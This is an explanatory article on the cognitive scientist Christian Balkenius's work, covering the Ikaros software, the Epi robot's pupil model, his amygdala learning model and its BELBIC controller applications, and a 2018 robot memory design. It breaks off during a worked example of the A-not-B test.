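# Christian Balkenius on robot cognition and artificial consciousness

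## Balkenius's career, the Ikaros software and the Epi robot

Christian Balkenius is professor of cognitive science at Lund University in Sweden. Working mostly with colleagues, he builds computer models of brain systems and runs them in robots. In 2018 he, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors and others published a design for a robot's memory, and they have argued that a robot with this kind of memory would have a basic form of consciousness. Since 2001 he and his colleagues have developed Ikaros, an open software framework for building brain models and controlling robots. In 2020 they described Epi, a humanoid robot that runs on Ikaros.

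Balkenius came to cognitive science from mathematics, linguistics and computer science, with a little philosophy and psychology, according to Lund University's *Robots*, a magazine interview from before the autumn of 2020. He finished his doctoral thesis in 1995. His Lund University profile lists his main interest as cognitive development, which he studies by designing models from neurophysiological data and using them to control humanoid robots. In the interview he complained that robot researchers often claim to have advanced further than they have, partly to win grants and partly because academic careers reward quick publication. He also said, before ChatGPT was released, that robots would not become smarter than people in his lifetime.

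He has directed the graduate school of WASP-HS, a national Swedish programme on the consequences of AI for people and society, since the school took its first doctoral students in 2020. Those students study questions such as whether an AI system can bear legal responsibility and how robots change health care, as Hansson reported in *AI researchers of tomorrow shaping the future of artificial intelligence*. The programme began with 660 million kronor from the Wallenberg Foundations and a plan for 70 doctoral students. The Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS* now puts the grant at 765 million kronor for 2019–2031 and the number of students at about 100. Lund University's undated page *Christian Balkenius* still lists him as the school's director. The sociologist Christofer Edling heads the programme as a whole.

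Much of his research belongs to developmental robotics, also called epigenetic robotics. Researchers in this field study robots that gain abilities step by step, as infants do. For example, they might let a robot wave its arm, watch its hand and gradually learn which commands bring the hand to a ball, instead of programming it to grasp the ball. Balkenius's publication list at Lund includes the proceedings of the eighth Epigenetic Robotics conference in 2008, which he co-edited, and a paper for the ninth. He also edited the 2012 proceedings of a related conference, Simulation of Adaptive Behavior, with Tom Ziemke and John Hallam, according to the dblp bibliography.

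### System-level brain models

An infant sees, wants, remembers and moves at the same time, and a robot that is to develop like one needs a control system in which these abilities affect each other. For this, the Lund group uses system-level brain models, which describe how several brain systems together produce behaviour, rather than how single neurons work. In *System-level brain modeling*, Johansson, Tjøstheim and Balkenius (2025) place such models between detailed simulations of neural circuits and the abstract architectures of cognitive psychology, in which a box may just be labelled "memory". Each component of a system-level model represents a brain region, usually a whole nucleus (a cluster of neurons) or a field of neurons. The model doesn't need a separate component for attention. If it attends to things, it does so through the interaction of many components, none of which could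 be called attention on its own.

They justify working at this level mostly on practical grounds. Components are modular, so a researcher can replace one model of the cerebellum with a rival and see how the robot's behaviour changes. Small models combine into larger ones, and a modeller can hide a finished subsystem inside a single component, which keeps a model of hundreds of regions readable. The models also need little computing power. The pupil model described below, for example, runs in real time on an ordinary Apple Mac Mini. Because the models produce behaviour, researchers can compare them with people and animals in experiments.

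A system-level model leaves out most of the brain, including ion channels, individual spikes and the wiring inside a region, and reduces each component to one equation or algorithm. The three researchers accept this loss on principle, because a model without simplification would be as hard to understand as the brain itself. A more troubling gap is unintended: neuroscientists still know rather little about how brain regions influence each other, whereas an engineer who makes a system-level model of an aircraft knows the parts and how the whole should behave. The three also point out a risk of circularity, because researchers who expect the brain to consist of modules for memory, attention and motor control tend to find those modules and then build them.

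Much therefore depends on testing. A modeller can compare the model's connections with the connectome, the map of the brain's actual connections, largely by comparing two graphs. Comparing a component's activity with that of the region it represents is harder, because brain regions feed back into one another so heavily that it is hard to say what any one of them outputs. *System-level brain modeling* treats behaviour as the main test. The modeller runs the model through published experiments, condition by condition, and checks whether it does what the subjects did. Sometimes the modeller checks only the direction of an effect, such as a larger response in one condition than in another, and sometimes the exact numbers. With a robot, it is usually only the direction. A robot's reaction times depend on its motors, so matching them to a human's would be pointless, but the modeller can still check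 whether they shorten with practice in the same way.

The three researchers also require a model to use the same parameters for every experiment, which many models fail to do. One example they give is the Rescorla–Wagner model, a famous account of how animals learn that one stimulus predicts another. It reproduces a wide range of conditioning results, but only if the modeller changes its parameters for each experimental protocol. Similarly, they think the success of a large artificial neural network explains little about the brain, because a network with enough adjustable weights can learn to do almost anything.

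They also acknowledge a weakness in their own practice. Ideally, a model would predict the result of an experiment that nobody had yet done, but this seldom happens, because modellers and experimenters are mostly different people, and modellers can change a model in an instant while an experiment takes months or years. They instead try to explain as many known findings as possible with as few assumptions as possible. This gives a model weaker support, since a modeller who knows the findings can unintentionally steer the model towards them.

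### How Ikaros works

Ikaros is the software in which the group writes and runs such models. Balkenius, Morén and Johansson (2006), in *System-Level Cognitive Modeling with Ikaros*, describe its basic unit, the module, as an algorithm with inputs and outputs. A module may model the amygdala, detect edges in an image or pass commands to a motor. The user writes a text file that lists the modules, sets their parameters and states which output goes to which input. Connected modules can together serve as a single module in a larger model. Balkenius and his co-authors insist that a module in Ikaros is just a part of a model, and that using modules does not commit anyone to the view that the mind itself is modular.

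The one firm restriction in Ikaros is that the connections between modules carry only matrices of numbers. The numbers have no fixed meaning in Ikaros and can represent the brightness values of an image, the activity of a population of neurons or the angles of an arm. Because every connection uses this format, one researcher's module will usually fit into another's model. However, the format suits numerical signals much better than symbols and rules, and in the 2006 version the size of every matrix was fixed once the program had started. That limit is slightly odd in a tool for robots that are supposed to develop, but it applied only to the connections, and programmers could let a module reorganise itself internally in any way they liked.

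Time advances in discrete steps called ticks. At each tick the kernel, the central part of the program, calls every module once, then simultaneously copies all the outputs to the inputs they feed. Each module therefore works with what the others produced one tick earlier. This keeps the order of events well defined even when modules form loops, as brain regions do, but it also means that a signal needs ten ticks to cross ten connections. The group later added connections without this delay, where the receiving module reads its input directly from the memory the sender has just written to. These connections cannot form a loop, because each module in the loop would have to run before the others. At start-up, the kernel checks for such loops and sorts the modules so that each sender on a no-delay connection runs before its receiver.

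How long a tick takes to compute hardly matters in a simulation, but a robot's arm keeps moving while the computer is busy. In real-time mode, the kernel checks that each tick finished within its allotted time, then waits until the next one is due.

The path from camera to motor is easiest to follow in the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light, which the group has modelled in Ikaros and run on Epi. A camera module sends the picture as a matrix of pixel values to a module representing the retina, which holds it as a grey-scale image. The brightness signal then passes, as a single number, through modules representing three stations of the human reflex: the pretectal area in the midbrain, the Edinger–Westphal nucleus and the ciliary ganglion behind the eye. The ciliary ganglion module sends its output to the controller of a small motor, which narrows the pupil. Epi does most of its processing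 at 40 ticks a second, or 25 milliseconds a tick. With the standard one-tick delay on each of the five connections, the command would reach the motor 125 milliseconds after the picture left the camera. If all the connections had zero delay, it could arrive within a single tick.

By version 2, which Balkenius, Johansson and Tjøstheim presented in *Ikaros* (2020), more than 100 people had contributed code and more than 100 scientific publications had reported work with the system. These are respectable figures for academic software, though the publications must include the group's own. In 2006 Balkenius and colleagues had a larger hope, that Ikaros would change the whole practice of system-level modelling by combining models with a database of experimental results and standard benchmarks. In 2025 the group still described benchmarks for brain models as a future task for the field.

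### Epi and its pupils

*Epi* (Johansson, Tjøstheim and Balkenius, 2020) presents the robot as an open platform for developmental robotics. Epi has the proportions of a child but is plainly a machine, which agrees with Balkenius's view that robots should look like what they are. The neck has two degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement). Each eye contains a camera and turns sideways independently, so the robot can judge depth by comparing two images. Each arm has five degrees of freedom, three in the shoulder and one each in the elbow and wrist.

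The hands are a good example of using mechanics to simplify control. The thumb is fixed, and a single motor drives the four fingers through a mechanism that distributes its force among them. The hand therefore closes around an object of any shape without the software having to calculate each finger's position. The rigid parts are 3D-printed, and the joints and tendons are polyurethane rubber. The robot's mouth is a grid of small lights. Its irises can change colour, and its pupils widen and narrow.

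Movable pupils give the group an unusually convenient way to test a brain model. Human pupils respond to light, novelty, emotion and mental effort, and psychologists have measured these responses for decades. A model that reproduces them has to combine several brain systems to produce one number, the width of the pupil.

Most of the nuclei in the model obey the same equation, in which $x$ is the activity of a nucleus:

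$$\epsilon \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha + \frac{\beta}{1+S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i w_i u_i - \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{M} I_j - x$$

The excitatory inputs $E_i$ raise the activity, and the inhibitory inputs $I_j$ lower it. The shunting inhibition $S$ divides the excitation instead of subtracting from it. The weights $w_i$ equal 1 everywhere except in the amygdala and the cerebellum, where learning changes them. The gains $u_i$ are normally 1 and adapt slowly to the average input. The constant $\alpha$ is the resting level, and $\epsilon$ sets how slowly the nucleus responds. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ normally equal $1/N$ and $1/M$, so the nucleus averages its inputs and does not overload when the modeller adds more connections.

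If the inputs hold steady, $x$ settles at the resting level, plus the average excitation divided by $1+S$, minus the average inhibition. With a resting level of 0, an excitation of 0.8, a shunting inhibition of 1 and no other inhibition, $x$ settles at 0.4. The nucleus then outputs $\arctan(x)/\arctan(1)$, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and slightly raises the values between them, in this case from 0.4 to about 0.48.

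Johansson and Balkenius reported the first results in 2018. In simulation, the model reproduced the light reflex, including the shape of the response and how it varied with the strength of the light. The simulated pupil widened more for new pictures than for familiar ones, and widened for both pleasant and unpleasant emotional pictures. It narrowed for pictures of the sun that were no brighter than other pictures, as people's pupils do, because the cerebellum component had learned to associate such images with light. It narrowed less in response to light after a stimulus that training had linked with fear.

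Two extensions of the model followed in 2019. One reproduced pupillary contagion, the tendency of people's pupils to widen when they see wide pupils. The model responded more to larger circles and not at all to squares. It also produced a curve like the one psychologists find when people do increasingly hard sums. The model has no component that does arithmetic, and the curve came from simulated training and emotional conditioning. In the other, familiarity and gentle touch raised a simulated measure of trust, painful touch lowered it, and wider pupils accompanied pain and distrust.

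*System-level brain modeling* describes the model as having almost no parameters, and attributes all the qualitative results, and even the relation between the times the pupil needs to widen and to narrow, to its anatomical structure. If so, the results are better evidence than a close fit from a network with thousands of free weights, because there was little to adjust. However, the modellers did tune the delay in the cerebellum to make conditioning work best at the interval known from experiments, so that result was partly built in. All the comparisons are with earlier findings, so the model has yet to pass the harder test of predicting something new.

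Moving the model to Epi took few changes. The group replaced the visual cortex component with one that could categorise objects in the images from the robot's two cameras, and replaced the tuned delay with a series of delays that could handle the irregular timing of real events. They also sent the output to the motors that control the robot's pupils. The robot could then go through the same experiments as the simulation. But the published matches with human data come from the simulations. The work on the robot mainly shows that the model works in real time with real cameras and motors.

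The three researchers say that the pupil is a small part of behaviour. They are now building BAM, a much larger model meant to contain several hundred brain regions. An unfinished version already controlled Epi in 2025. They want to give the robot basic neurological tests, and then a long series of standard experiments on conditioning, attention, memory, eye-hand coordination and navigation. Hardly anyone has attempted such a series with a brain model in a robot.

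### Experiments with people

The lab also uses robots to study the people who interact with them. In *Humans Perform Social Movements in Response to Social Robot Movements*, Brinck, Heco, Sikström and colleagues (2020) asked whether people respond to how a robot moves as well as to the result of its movement. Balkenius was one of the six authors. A humanoid robot placed a block on a table in front of a person, who then had to put another block on top of it. In one condition, the robot's arm and upper body moved with the speed and path typical of humans acting with another person in mind. In a second, they moved like those of someone acting without regard to others. In the control condition, the movement was irregular for the situation. The researchers then classified each person's response as social or non-social based on where they looked and how their arm moved.

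The robot's manner did affect some participants. In several cases, those who saw the social movement responded with a similar one and tried to make eye contact with the robot. The researchers conclude that social interaction with a robot can arise from perception and movement alone, without anyone deciding to treat the machine as a partner. Several cases are limited evidence for this, and fall well short of showing that most people would react this way. The experiment is also evidence only about the participants, because the social intention behind the robot's movements came from the researchers, who had designed them in advance.

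A later project by other members of the lab reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. Lund University Humanities Lab's *Social robots and bodily synchronisation* describes how Valentina Fantasia, Trond Tjøstheim and others tracked people's bodies while they mirrored the movements of either a human or a robot. People synchronised less well with the robot than with the human. Their synchrony with the robot improved during the session, and those who synchronised better with it tended to feel more comfortable with it.

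## Models of learning, emotion and attention

### Conclusions from a neural network

Around 1990, cognitive scientists disagreed about whether thinking consists of applying rules to symbols or of activity spreading through networks of neuron-like units. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, argued that both descriptions can be true of the same system. They suggested that a network can draw a conclusion by passing activity between its units, much as a person can bid at an auction by raising a hand.

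They start from the schema, a pattern of activity that can stand for an object, a situation or an action. Each neuron has an activity between 0 and 1. A schema sets a minimum for every neuron, and the network represents the schema whenever all the neurons reach their minimums. A schema with higher minimums is therefore more specific. The pattern for "robin", for example, would include the whole pattern for "bird" and more.

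When input arrives, activity spreads until the network settles into a stable state, or attractor. Balkenius and Gärdenfors treat this settling as inference. They hold the input fixed in the meantime, because a network can otherwise suppress part of what it receives. The conclusions are all the schemata that the final state contains. In symbols, a schema $\alpha$ leads to the conclusion $\beta$ exactly when

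$$[\alpha]^{\alpha} \geq \beta$$

where $[\alpha]^{\alpha}$ is the state the network reaches with $\alpha$ held fixed.

In everyday reasoning, a new premise often cancels a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. Suppose that a network has neurons for "bird", "flies" and "penguin", and that "bird" excites "flies" while "penguin" inhibits it more strongly. When only "bird" is given, the network settles with "flies" active, but when "penguin" is given too, it settles with "flies" inactive. The small network in the 1991 paper works in this way, though its neurons have no such labels.

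The two researchers then compared their networks with the rules logicians had proposed for nonmonotonic reasoning. Under one important rule, cumulativity, adding a conclusion to the premises should not change the other conclusions. A network that simply sums its inputs can break this rule. In their counterexample, neurons 1 and 4 excite each other, so each leads to the other and both should have the same consequences. But neuron 1 also excites neuron 2, neuron 4 also excites neuron 3, and neurons 2 and 3 strongly inhibit each other. Whichever of neurons 2 and 3 receives its input first suppresses the other, so the conclusion depends on where the activity started.

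The fault disappeared under a more realistic rule, where excitation has less effect on a neuron near its maximum and inhibition has less effect on one near zero. Both starting points then led to the same final state. Every network of this kind that the two simulated obeyed cumulativity, but they did not prove that all such networks must. The scheme is also weaker than a language, because a schema can contain other schemata but not itself, which leaves no obvious way to represent a sentence inside a sentence.

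Gärdenfors used the result in a solo paper to argue that the symbolic and the neural are two perspectives on one process. He and Balkenius extended the idea from logic to similarity in *Spaces in the Brain* (2016). Psychologists can turn people's judgements of similarity into a space in which, for instance, orange lies between red and yellow. Balkenius and Gärdenfors argued that such spaces emerge from neural activity when the brain reduces it to fewer dimensions while keeping similar things close together.

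### The 1995 thesis and Brooks's robots

A network that only fills in missing information has nothing to make it act. In his doctoral thesis, *Natural Intelligence in Artificial Creatures* (1995), Balkenius tried to identify all the systems a simple animal needs and to make them work together, even if each was only a miniature. He put consistency ahead of agreement with experimental data, almost the reverse of the group's later practice with brain models.

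Balkenius also rejected the search for general laws of learning. He argued that animals rely on many specialised mechanisms and instincts, and that any attempt to build artificial intelligence from one or a few simple principles was bound to fail. His prediction about AI has held up poorly, since today's language models get most of their abilities from one kind of network and a simple training objective. His claim about animals is separate, and he could draw on a hundred years of experiments to support it.

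A shorter paper, *Natural Intelligence for Autonomous Agents* (1994), shows how the parts were supposed to fit together. The creature is a simulated vehicle with a motor on each side and pairs of smell sensors at the front. In the lowest layer, each sensor speeds up the motor on the opposite side, so the vehicle turns towards a smell without calculating where it comes from. A second layer uses reinforcement learning to estimate the reward each action will bring in each situation, and selects the action with the highest estimate. A third layer is an internal model, in which the creature could try out actions before performing them.

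A motivational system chooses between goals by weighing the creature's needs against its current perceptions and learned expectations. A robot on its way to recharge its batteries might therefore stop to inspect a gate it passes, then continue to the socket.

The design owes much to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who in the 1980s began building robots that kept no model of the world. In Brooks's "subsumption architecture", each layer connects sensors directly to motors, and a higher layer such as exploration can override a lower one such as avoiding obstacles. Balkenius adopted the layers and the insistence on building complete creatures. Brooks considered central control unnecessary, but Balkenius thought that behaviours would interfere with each other more as their number grew. Something has to choose between them, because one part of an agent cannot search for food while another part tries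 to do something incompatible.

Balkenius's design also allowed the creature a model of the world, as long as it could manage without one. If the model was wrong, the lower layers would take over. In 1994 he had not yet built the planning layer, mainly because he found it hard to think of a setting where planning would make a difference. Unlike Brooks, who insisted on real robots, he worked in simulation because it was faster, but he conceded that nobody could be sure the design would work until they had tested it on a physical robot.

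Balkenius demonstrated a simulated creature getting round a barrier. It smells food on the other side and heads straight for it, expecting more reward with every step. At the barrier, the expected increase does not come. The creature has one learning system for rewards, $Q^+$, and another for disappointments, $Q^-$, and it chooses actions by the difference between them. Each failed attempt increases $Q^-$ until it cancels the attraction of the smell, and the creature goes round.

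Balkenius's creature learned this in one trial. In an equivalent situation, a reinforcement learner designed by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto needed about 500 trials to learn the path and more than 5,000 to behave optimally. Balkenius admits the comparison is not entirely fair, because their learner tried actions at random while his had a reactive layer to guide it. The pair of opposed learning systems is the more lasting idea. The creature never loses its attraction to the food, but learns a second response that cancels the attraction where it doesn't help.

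### Emotional learning in the amygdala

The same arrangement is at the centre of the model that Balkenius built with his doctoral student Jan Morén. They presented it at a conference in Paris in *A computational model of emotional learning in the amygdala* (Morén and Balkenius, 2000), and Morén revised it in his thesis, *Emotion and Learning* (Morén, 2002). By "emotion" Morén means an animal's reaction to something as good or bad, rather than a feeling. The animal reacts this way either because the thing is good or bad in itself, like pain, or because it has come to predict something that is.

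The model has four parts. The thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, and the sensory cortex deliver cues such as a light or a tone. Both are little more than placeholders. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, learns which cues predict a reward or punishment. The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, learns when to suppress the amygdala's reaction.

Each cue $i$ has a strength $S_i$, a weight $V_i$ in the amygdala and a weight $W_i$ in the orbitofrontal cortex. The amygdala's total output is $A = \sum_i S_i V_i$, and the orbitofrontal cortex's is $O = \sum_i S_i W_i$. In the 2002 version, the emotional reaction $E$ is the difference between them:

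$$E = [A - O]^+$$

The notation $[x]^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The amygdala learns by the rule

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha S_i [R - A]^+$$

where $R$ is the strength of the reinforcer (the reward or punishment) and $\alpha$ is here the learning rate. The amygdala learns as long as the reinforcer is stronger than it predicted. This is close to the Rescorla–Wagner model, except that the bracket prevents the weights from ever decreasing. Morén defends this on the ground that an animal pays too high a price for retesting a danger, and cites studies in which conditioning in the amygdala was permanent or very hard to reverse.

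The orbitofrontal cortex has a learning rate $\beta$ and an internal error signal $R_o$:

$$\Delta W_i = \beta S_i R_o, \qquad R_o = \begin{cases} [A - R]^+ - O & \text{if } R \neq 0 \\ [A - O]^+ & \text{if } R = 0 \end{cases}$$

When a reinforcer arrives, the orbitofrontal cortex adjusts its inhibition to match the amount by which the amygdala's response exceeds the reinforcer. When no reinforcer arrives, it increases the inhibition until it fully suppresses the amygdala's response. The orbitofrontal cortex's weights can decrease as well as increase.

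The 2000 version had one more input, a coarse signal that went straight from the thalamus to the amygdala and equalled the strength of the strongest cue present. Brains have such a direct pathway, and with it the model could still react to some cues after simulated damage to the sensory cortex. But the signal is the same whichever cue produces it, so if its weight follows the usual learning rule, a creature that learns to fear a tone will also react to a light that has never preceded anything bad. Morén found that the signal interfered so much with normal learning that he removed it.

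### One cue, step by step

A single cue shows how the two learning rules divide the work. Let the cue and the reinforcer both have strength 1, let both learning rates be 0.5, and let both weights start at 0. After each trial the values are:

| Phase | Trial | Amygdala weight $V$ | Orbitofrontal weight $W$ | Reaction $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition (cue and reinforcer) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
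| | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| | 3 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| | many | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extinction (cue alone) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| | 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| | many | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relearning (cue and reinforcer) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| | 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

On the first trial the amygdala's prediction is 0, so the error is 1 and $V$ rises by half of that. On the second trial the error is 0.5, and $V$ rises by 0.25. The orbitofrontal cortex has nothing to suppress on either trial.

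In extinction, the cue appears without the reinforcer. The amygdala's error is now $0 - 1 = -1$, which the bracket turns into 0, so $V$ doesn't change. Without the orbitofrontal cortex, the creature would react to the cue at full strength forever. Instead, $W$ rises and the reaction fades, although the original association is intact. When the reinforcer returns, the amygdala has nothing new to learn, and the old reaction reappears as $W$ falls.

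Animals usually relearn faster than they learned the first time, an effect called savings. In this example, the reaction grows through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 both times, so there are no savings. The permanent memory in the amygdala therefore does not by itself produce savings after complete extinction. The orbitofrontal cortex must also learn faster than the amygdala. Morén's simulations, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 0.4, did show savings, but this result depends on rates he chose without fitting them to animal data.

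### What the model reproduces

Blocking follows more directly from the equations. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts a shock, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. In the model, the light alone brings $A$ up to $R$, which leaves no error to drive learning about the tone. If the shock becomes stronger when the tone appears, there is an error again, and the tone becomes partly associated with the shock. Morén obtained both results in simulation.

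The model also learned to distinguish two stimuli that shared a component, and to reverse its reactions when the reinforcer moved from one to the other. It reproduced conditioned inhibition, in which a cue that signals the absence of an expected reinforcer comes to suppress reactions to other cues. In the model, this happens because the cue has gained a weight in the orbitofrontal cortex.

With the orbitofrontal part disabled, the model learned reactions but could not extinguish them, which Morén considered consistent with observations of patients with frontal-lobe damage. The anatomy is less certain, because later experiments on rats linked the fading of fear when an expected shock fails to come more closely to another frontal area, the infralimbic cortex. The division between a lasting association and a separate inhibition could still hold, but the inhibitory part might need a different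 label.

The model cannot learn positive patterning, a task in which an animal learns to react to two cues together but to neither alone. The model adds up the contributions of the cues, so if neither produces a reaction alone, the pair cannot produce one either. Morén's simulation seemed to show a small effect at first, but he traced it to the order of the trials. He later added a model of the hippocampus, which can represent a combination of cues as a separate cue.

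The basic model also does not represent time, so it cannot learn that a shock comes two seconds after a tone. Morén lists time-dependent effects as the model's main weakness even with the hippocampus added. In *Computational Models of Classical Conditioning*, Balkenius and Morén simulated five earlier competing models, including one by Balkenius, and found that each also had trouble with some of the animal data.

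### The model as an industrial controller

Engineers have used the model's amygdala and orbitofrontal equations to control machines. The resulting controller is called BELBIC, short for "brain emotional learning based intelligent controller". Its inputs describe the state of the machine, and its output $E$ is the command to the machine. The engineer has to define the reinforcer. *Biologically Inspired Swarm Dynamic Target Tracking and Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) presents a related controller for swarms of robots, in which the reinforcer is a weighted sum of the control error and the controller's own output.

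Such a controller is attractive because it can adjust itself while the machine is running, without a mathematical model of the machine. Mohammdi-Milasi, Lucas and Nadjar-Arrabi (2004), in *Speed control of an interior permanent magnet synchronous motor using BELBIC*, applied it to an electric motor and reported superior control. *A Fast Model Free Intelligent Controller Based on Fused Emotions* describes several combined BELBICs that ran a real overhead crane in a laboratory after a short training time.

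More recently, engineers have tried BELBIC in microgrids, small local power networks that can run separately from the main grid. Papageorgiou, Giannopoulos and Spantideas (2025) review this work in *Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating*. In one study they describe, BELBIC kept the frequency of an isolated microgrid steadier than several other controllers did, overshooting less and settling faster after disturbances. Those controllers included the standard PID controller, which acts on the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

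The model has also been used well outside machinery. *Design an Ontology for Cognitive Business Strategy Based on Customer Satisfaction* (2025) uses the 2000 version, including the thalamic signal that Morén had dropped. According to *Brain Emotional Learning-Based Prediction Model* (2016), BELBIC was the first practical controller based on emotion, and most of the later machine-learning methods inspired by emotion also build on Morén and Balkenius. These applications show that the equations make a useful adaptive controller, but they provide little evidence about the amygdala, because a rule can control a crane well even if no brain uses it.

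### Expecting what will be seen where

The hippocampus that Morén and Balkenius added to the model also gives it expectations about places. An animal that can attend to only one thing at a time has to look around, and it needs to remember what it saw in each direction. For each context, the model stores the stimuli it expects at each location. It compares them with what it now finds there and calculates a novelty value:

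$$N = \sum_i [M_i - S_i]^+$$

$M_i$ is the expected strength of stimulus $i$ at the location, and $S_i$ is the actual strength. If A is expected but only B is present, $N$ is 1, because A is missing. If both are present, $N$ is 0, because only the absence of an expected stimulus counts as novelty here.

Morén tested this in a simulation with two stimuli, A and B, and two locations. The model attended to the left and the right in turn. At first it found A on the left and B on the right, and it stored this arrangement as one context. When B replaced A on the left, the absence of A produced a novelty signal, and the model created a second context. The first context stayed active at half strength because B was still on the right.

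When the original arrangement returned, the model again detected a mismatch, but this time it went back to the first context instead of creating another. It switched between the two stored contexts in the same way when the arrangement changed once more. The model created a third context only when A appeared on the right, where it had never been.

The orbitofrontal cortex can use these contexts to suppress a reaction in one setting and permit it in another. A creature could stop fearing a tone in the room where the shocks have ended and still fear it elsewhere. Morén supplied the sequence of looks to the left and right himself and assigned the control of attention to a system outside the model.

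## A memory system designed for a conscious robot

Morén's model used its expectations about places mainly to detect changes. Balkenius and Tjøstheim, with Birger Johansson and Peter Gärdenfors, gave such expectations a larger role in *From Focused Thought to Reveries* (2018). They designed a robot memory that can represent things the robot does not currently see, replay earlier events and combine them into events that never happened.

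The team starts by distinguishing between sensations, perceptions and imaginations. Sensations are immediate sensory impressions, like an itch or a colour. Perceptions add information from memory, as when someone finds their way through their own home in the dark. Imaginations arise without current sensory input, and an organism has to block its sensations so they don't interfere. Perceptions and imaginations together form an inner world. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had argued that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out actions without performing them.

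The team considers an inner world necessary for consciousness, and takes two of Jean Piaget's tests of infants as minimal criteria for having one. The first is a test for object permanence, the ability to represent an object as still existing when it is out of sight. Piaget thought this ability developed between four and eight months, and some later researchers have put it earlier. In the second, the A-not-B test, an experimenter hides a toy under box A several times, and each time the infant finds it. The experimenter then hides the toy under box B while the infant watches. Infants of 7 to 10 months typically still look under A, but by 12 months they normally look under B.

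### How an attractor network remembers

The 2018 memory system performs recall by settling into attractors. In 1991, Balkenius and Gärdenfors used networks that settle in the same way to perform inference.

The best-known attractor network is the one the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. In its simplest form, each unit $i$ has a state $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and a connection of strength $w_{ij}$ links each pair of units. Every state of the whole network has an energy:

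$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

The energy is low when units with a positive connection agree and units with a negative connection differ. To store a pattern, the modeller makes the connections more positive between units that agree in it and more negative between units that differ. The pattern then usually lies at an energy minimum.

During recall, each unit in turn takes the sign of its total input, $h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} s_j$. If this flips the unit, the energy falls by $2|h_i|$. If connections are equally strong in both directions, the energy never rises, so the network must eventually stop changing.

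Suppose a network of four units has stored the pattern $(+1, +1, -1, -1)$, with each $w_{ij}$ equal to the product of the two units' values in the pattern. The pattern has an energy of $-6$. If the fourth unit starts with the wrong value, $+1$, the energy is 0. That unit receives a total input of $-3$ and flips, the energy falls to $-6$, and the network has recovered the memory. However, the opposite of the stored pattern, which was never stored, also has an energy of $-6$. Such unwanted resting states, or spurious attractors, become a bigger problem as a network stores more patterns.

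### Three networks and a comparator

The Lund model has three connected networks, each roughly corresponding to an area of the cortex. The identification network, or "what" system, stores objects as collections of properties and completes an object from a part of it. In one simulation, it had learned the shapes L, X and +. When the team activated part of the L, the network filled in the rest and its energy fell.

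The localization network, or "where" system, has a separate code for each place, and only one place can be active at a time. Connections between the two networks store which object was where. This helps keep the properties of different objects apart, so that a red cup and a blue ball are not recalled as a blue cup. Because the codes for different places do not overlap, they also let the identification network store more objects and avoid spurious attractors.

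The third network is a working memory, modelled on the prefrontal cortex. Each time the system perceives an object at a place, it recruits a new node for that pairing, and the activity of the older nodes falls slightly. The node can reactivate colours and shapes in the other networks while suppressing competing patterns, but it doesn't contain them itself. When a cue matches several nodes equally well, the most active one, normally the most recent, determines what the system recalls.

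A comparator checks sensory input against what memory has supplied. Any difference adds to a signal that the team calls surprise, whereas Morén's formula for novelty counted only the absence of an expected stimulus. The comparator also registers which features caused the surprise. A large enough mismatch resets the memory so that it can store the new stimulus quickly.

A network that only settles would stay in its first memory until new input arrived. The model has two mechanisms for moving to another memory. One is synaptic depression, a temporary weakening of the connections that hold the current pattern in place. The pattern eventually collapses, and the network tends to move to another that shares features with it. The other is a set of delayed associations, which link the network's state at one moment to its state a little later. If the robot has seen Y after X, X will later lead to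 Y. These associations run in only one direction, so the rule that energy never rises no longer holds, and the network can pass through a sequence.

### Recalling objects and places

To examine object permanence, the team showed the system objects X, Y and Z at places A, B and C. When they presented X again, the localization network activated A, and it activated B for Y and C for Z. In a second simulation, the team used the places as cues, and the system recalled the objects. The team also tried an ambiguous cue containing only the features X and Y shared. The state of the memory first moved towards a point between the two, then turned towards Y, which the system had seen more recently.

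The team concludes that the system has the properties essential for object permanence. It can recall where an object was and register surprise when the object is not there. But these simulations mostly show recall of learned pairs, which a simple lookup table could also provide.

A related simulation used delayed matching to sample, a standard test in which an animal sees an object and, after a delay, has to pick the same object from several. The system first received X. After the delay, it produced a surprise signal when Y appeared but not when X returned. The team assumed, but did not build, a separate mechanism that would choose the object that caused the least surprise.

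### The A-not-B test

The A-not-B test is harder because the model's memories conflict. The team repeatedly showed the model an object, X, at location A, then moved it to location B. The connections between the "what" and "where" networks then had a strong association between X and A and a weak one between X and B. The team then activated the pattern for X, the equivalent of asking where X is.

They did this with the output of working memory at two levels of gain, or strength. The model recalled A at low gain, which represented an infant's immature prefrontal cortex, and B at full gain.

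Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that the association with A has a strength of 0.8 and the one with B a strength of 0.3. Working memory contains several nodes for X at A and one for X at B. All of them match the cue, but the node for B is the most recent and therefore the most active. It adds its gain $g$ to the support for B and, through inhibition, subtracts the same amount from the support for A:

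| Gain $g$ | Support for A | Support for B | Place recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | B |

The model has a memory of X at B in every row, but at low gain it errs because habit outweighs this recent memory. This agrees with an earlier model by the psychologist Yuko Munakata, who explained the infants' error as a competition between a long-term memory trace and an active one.

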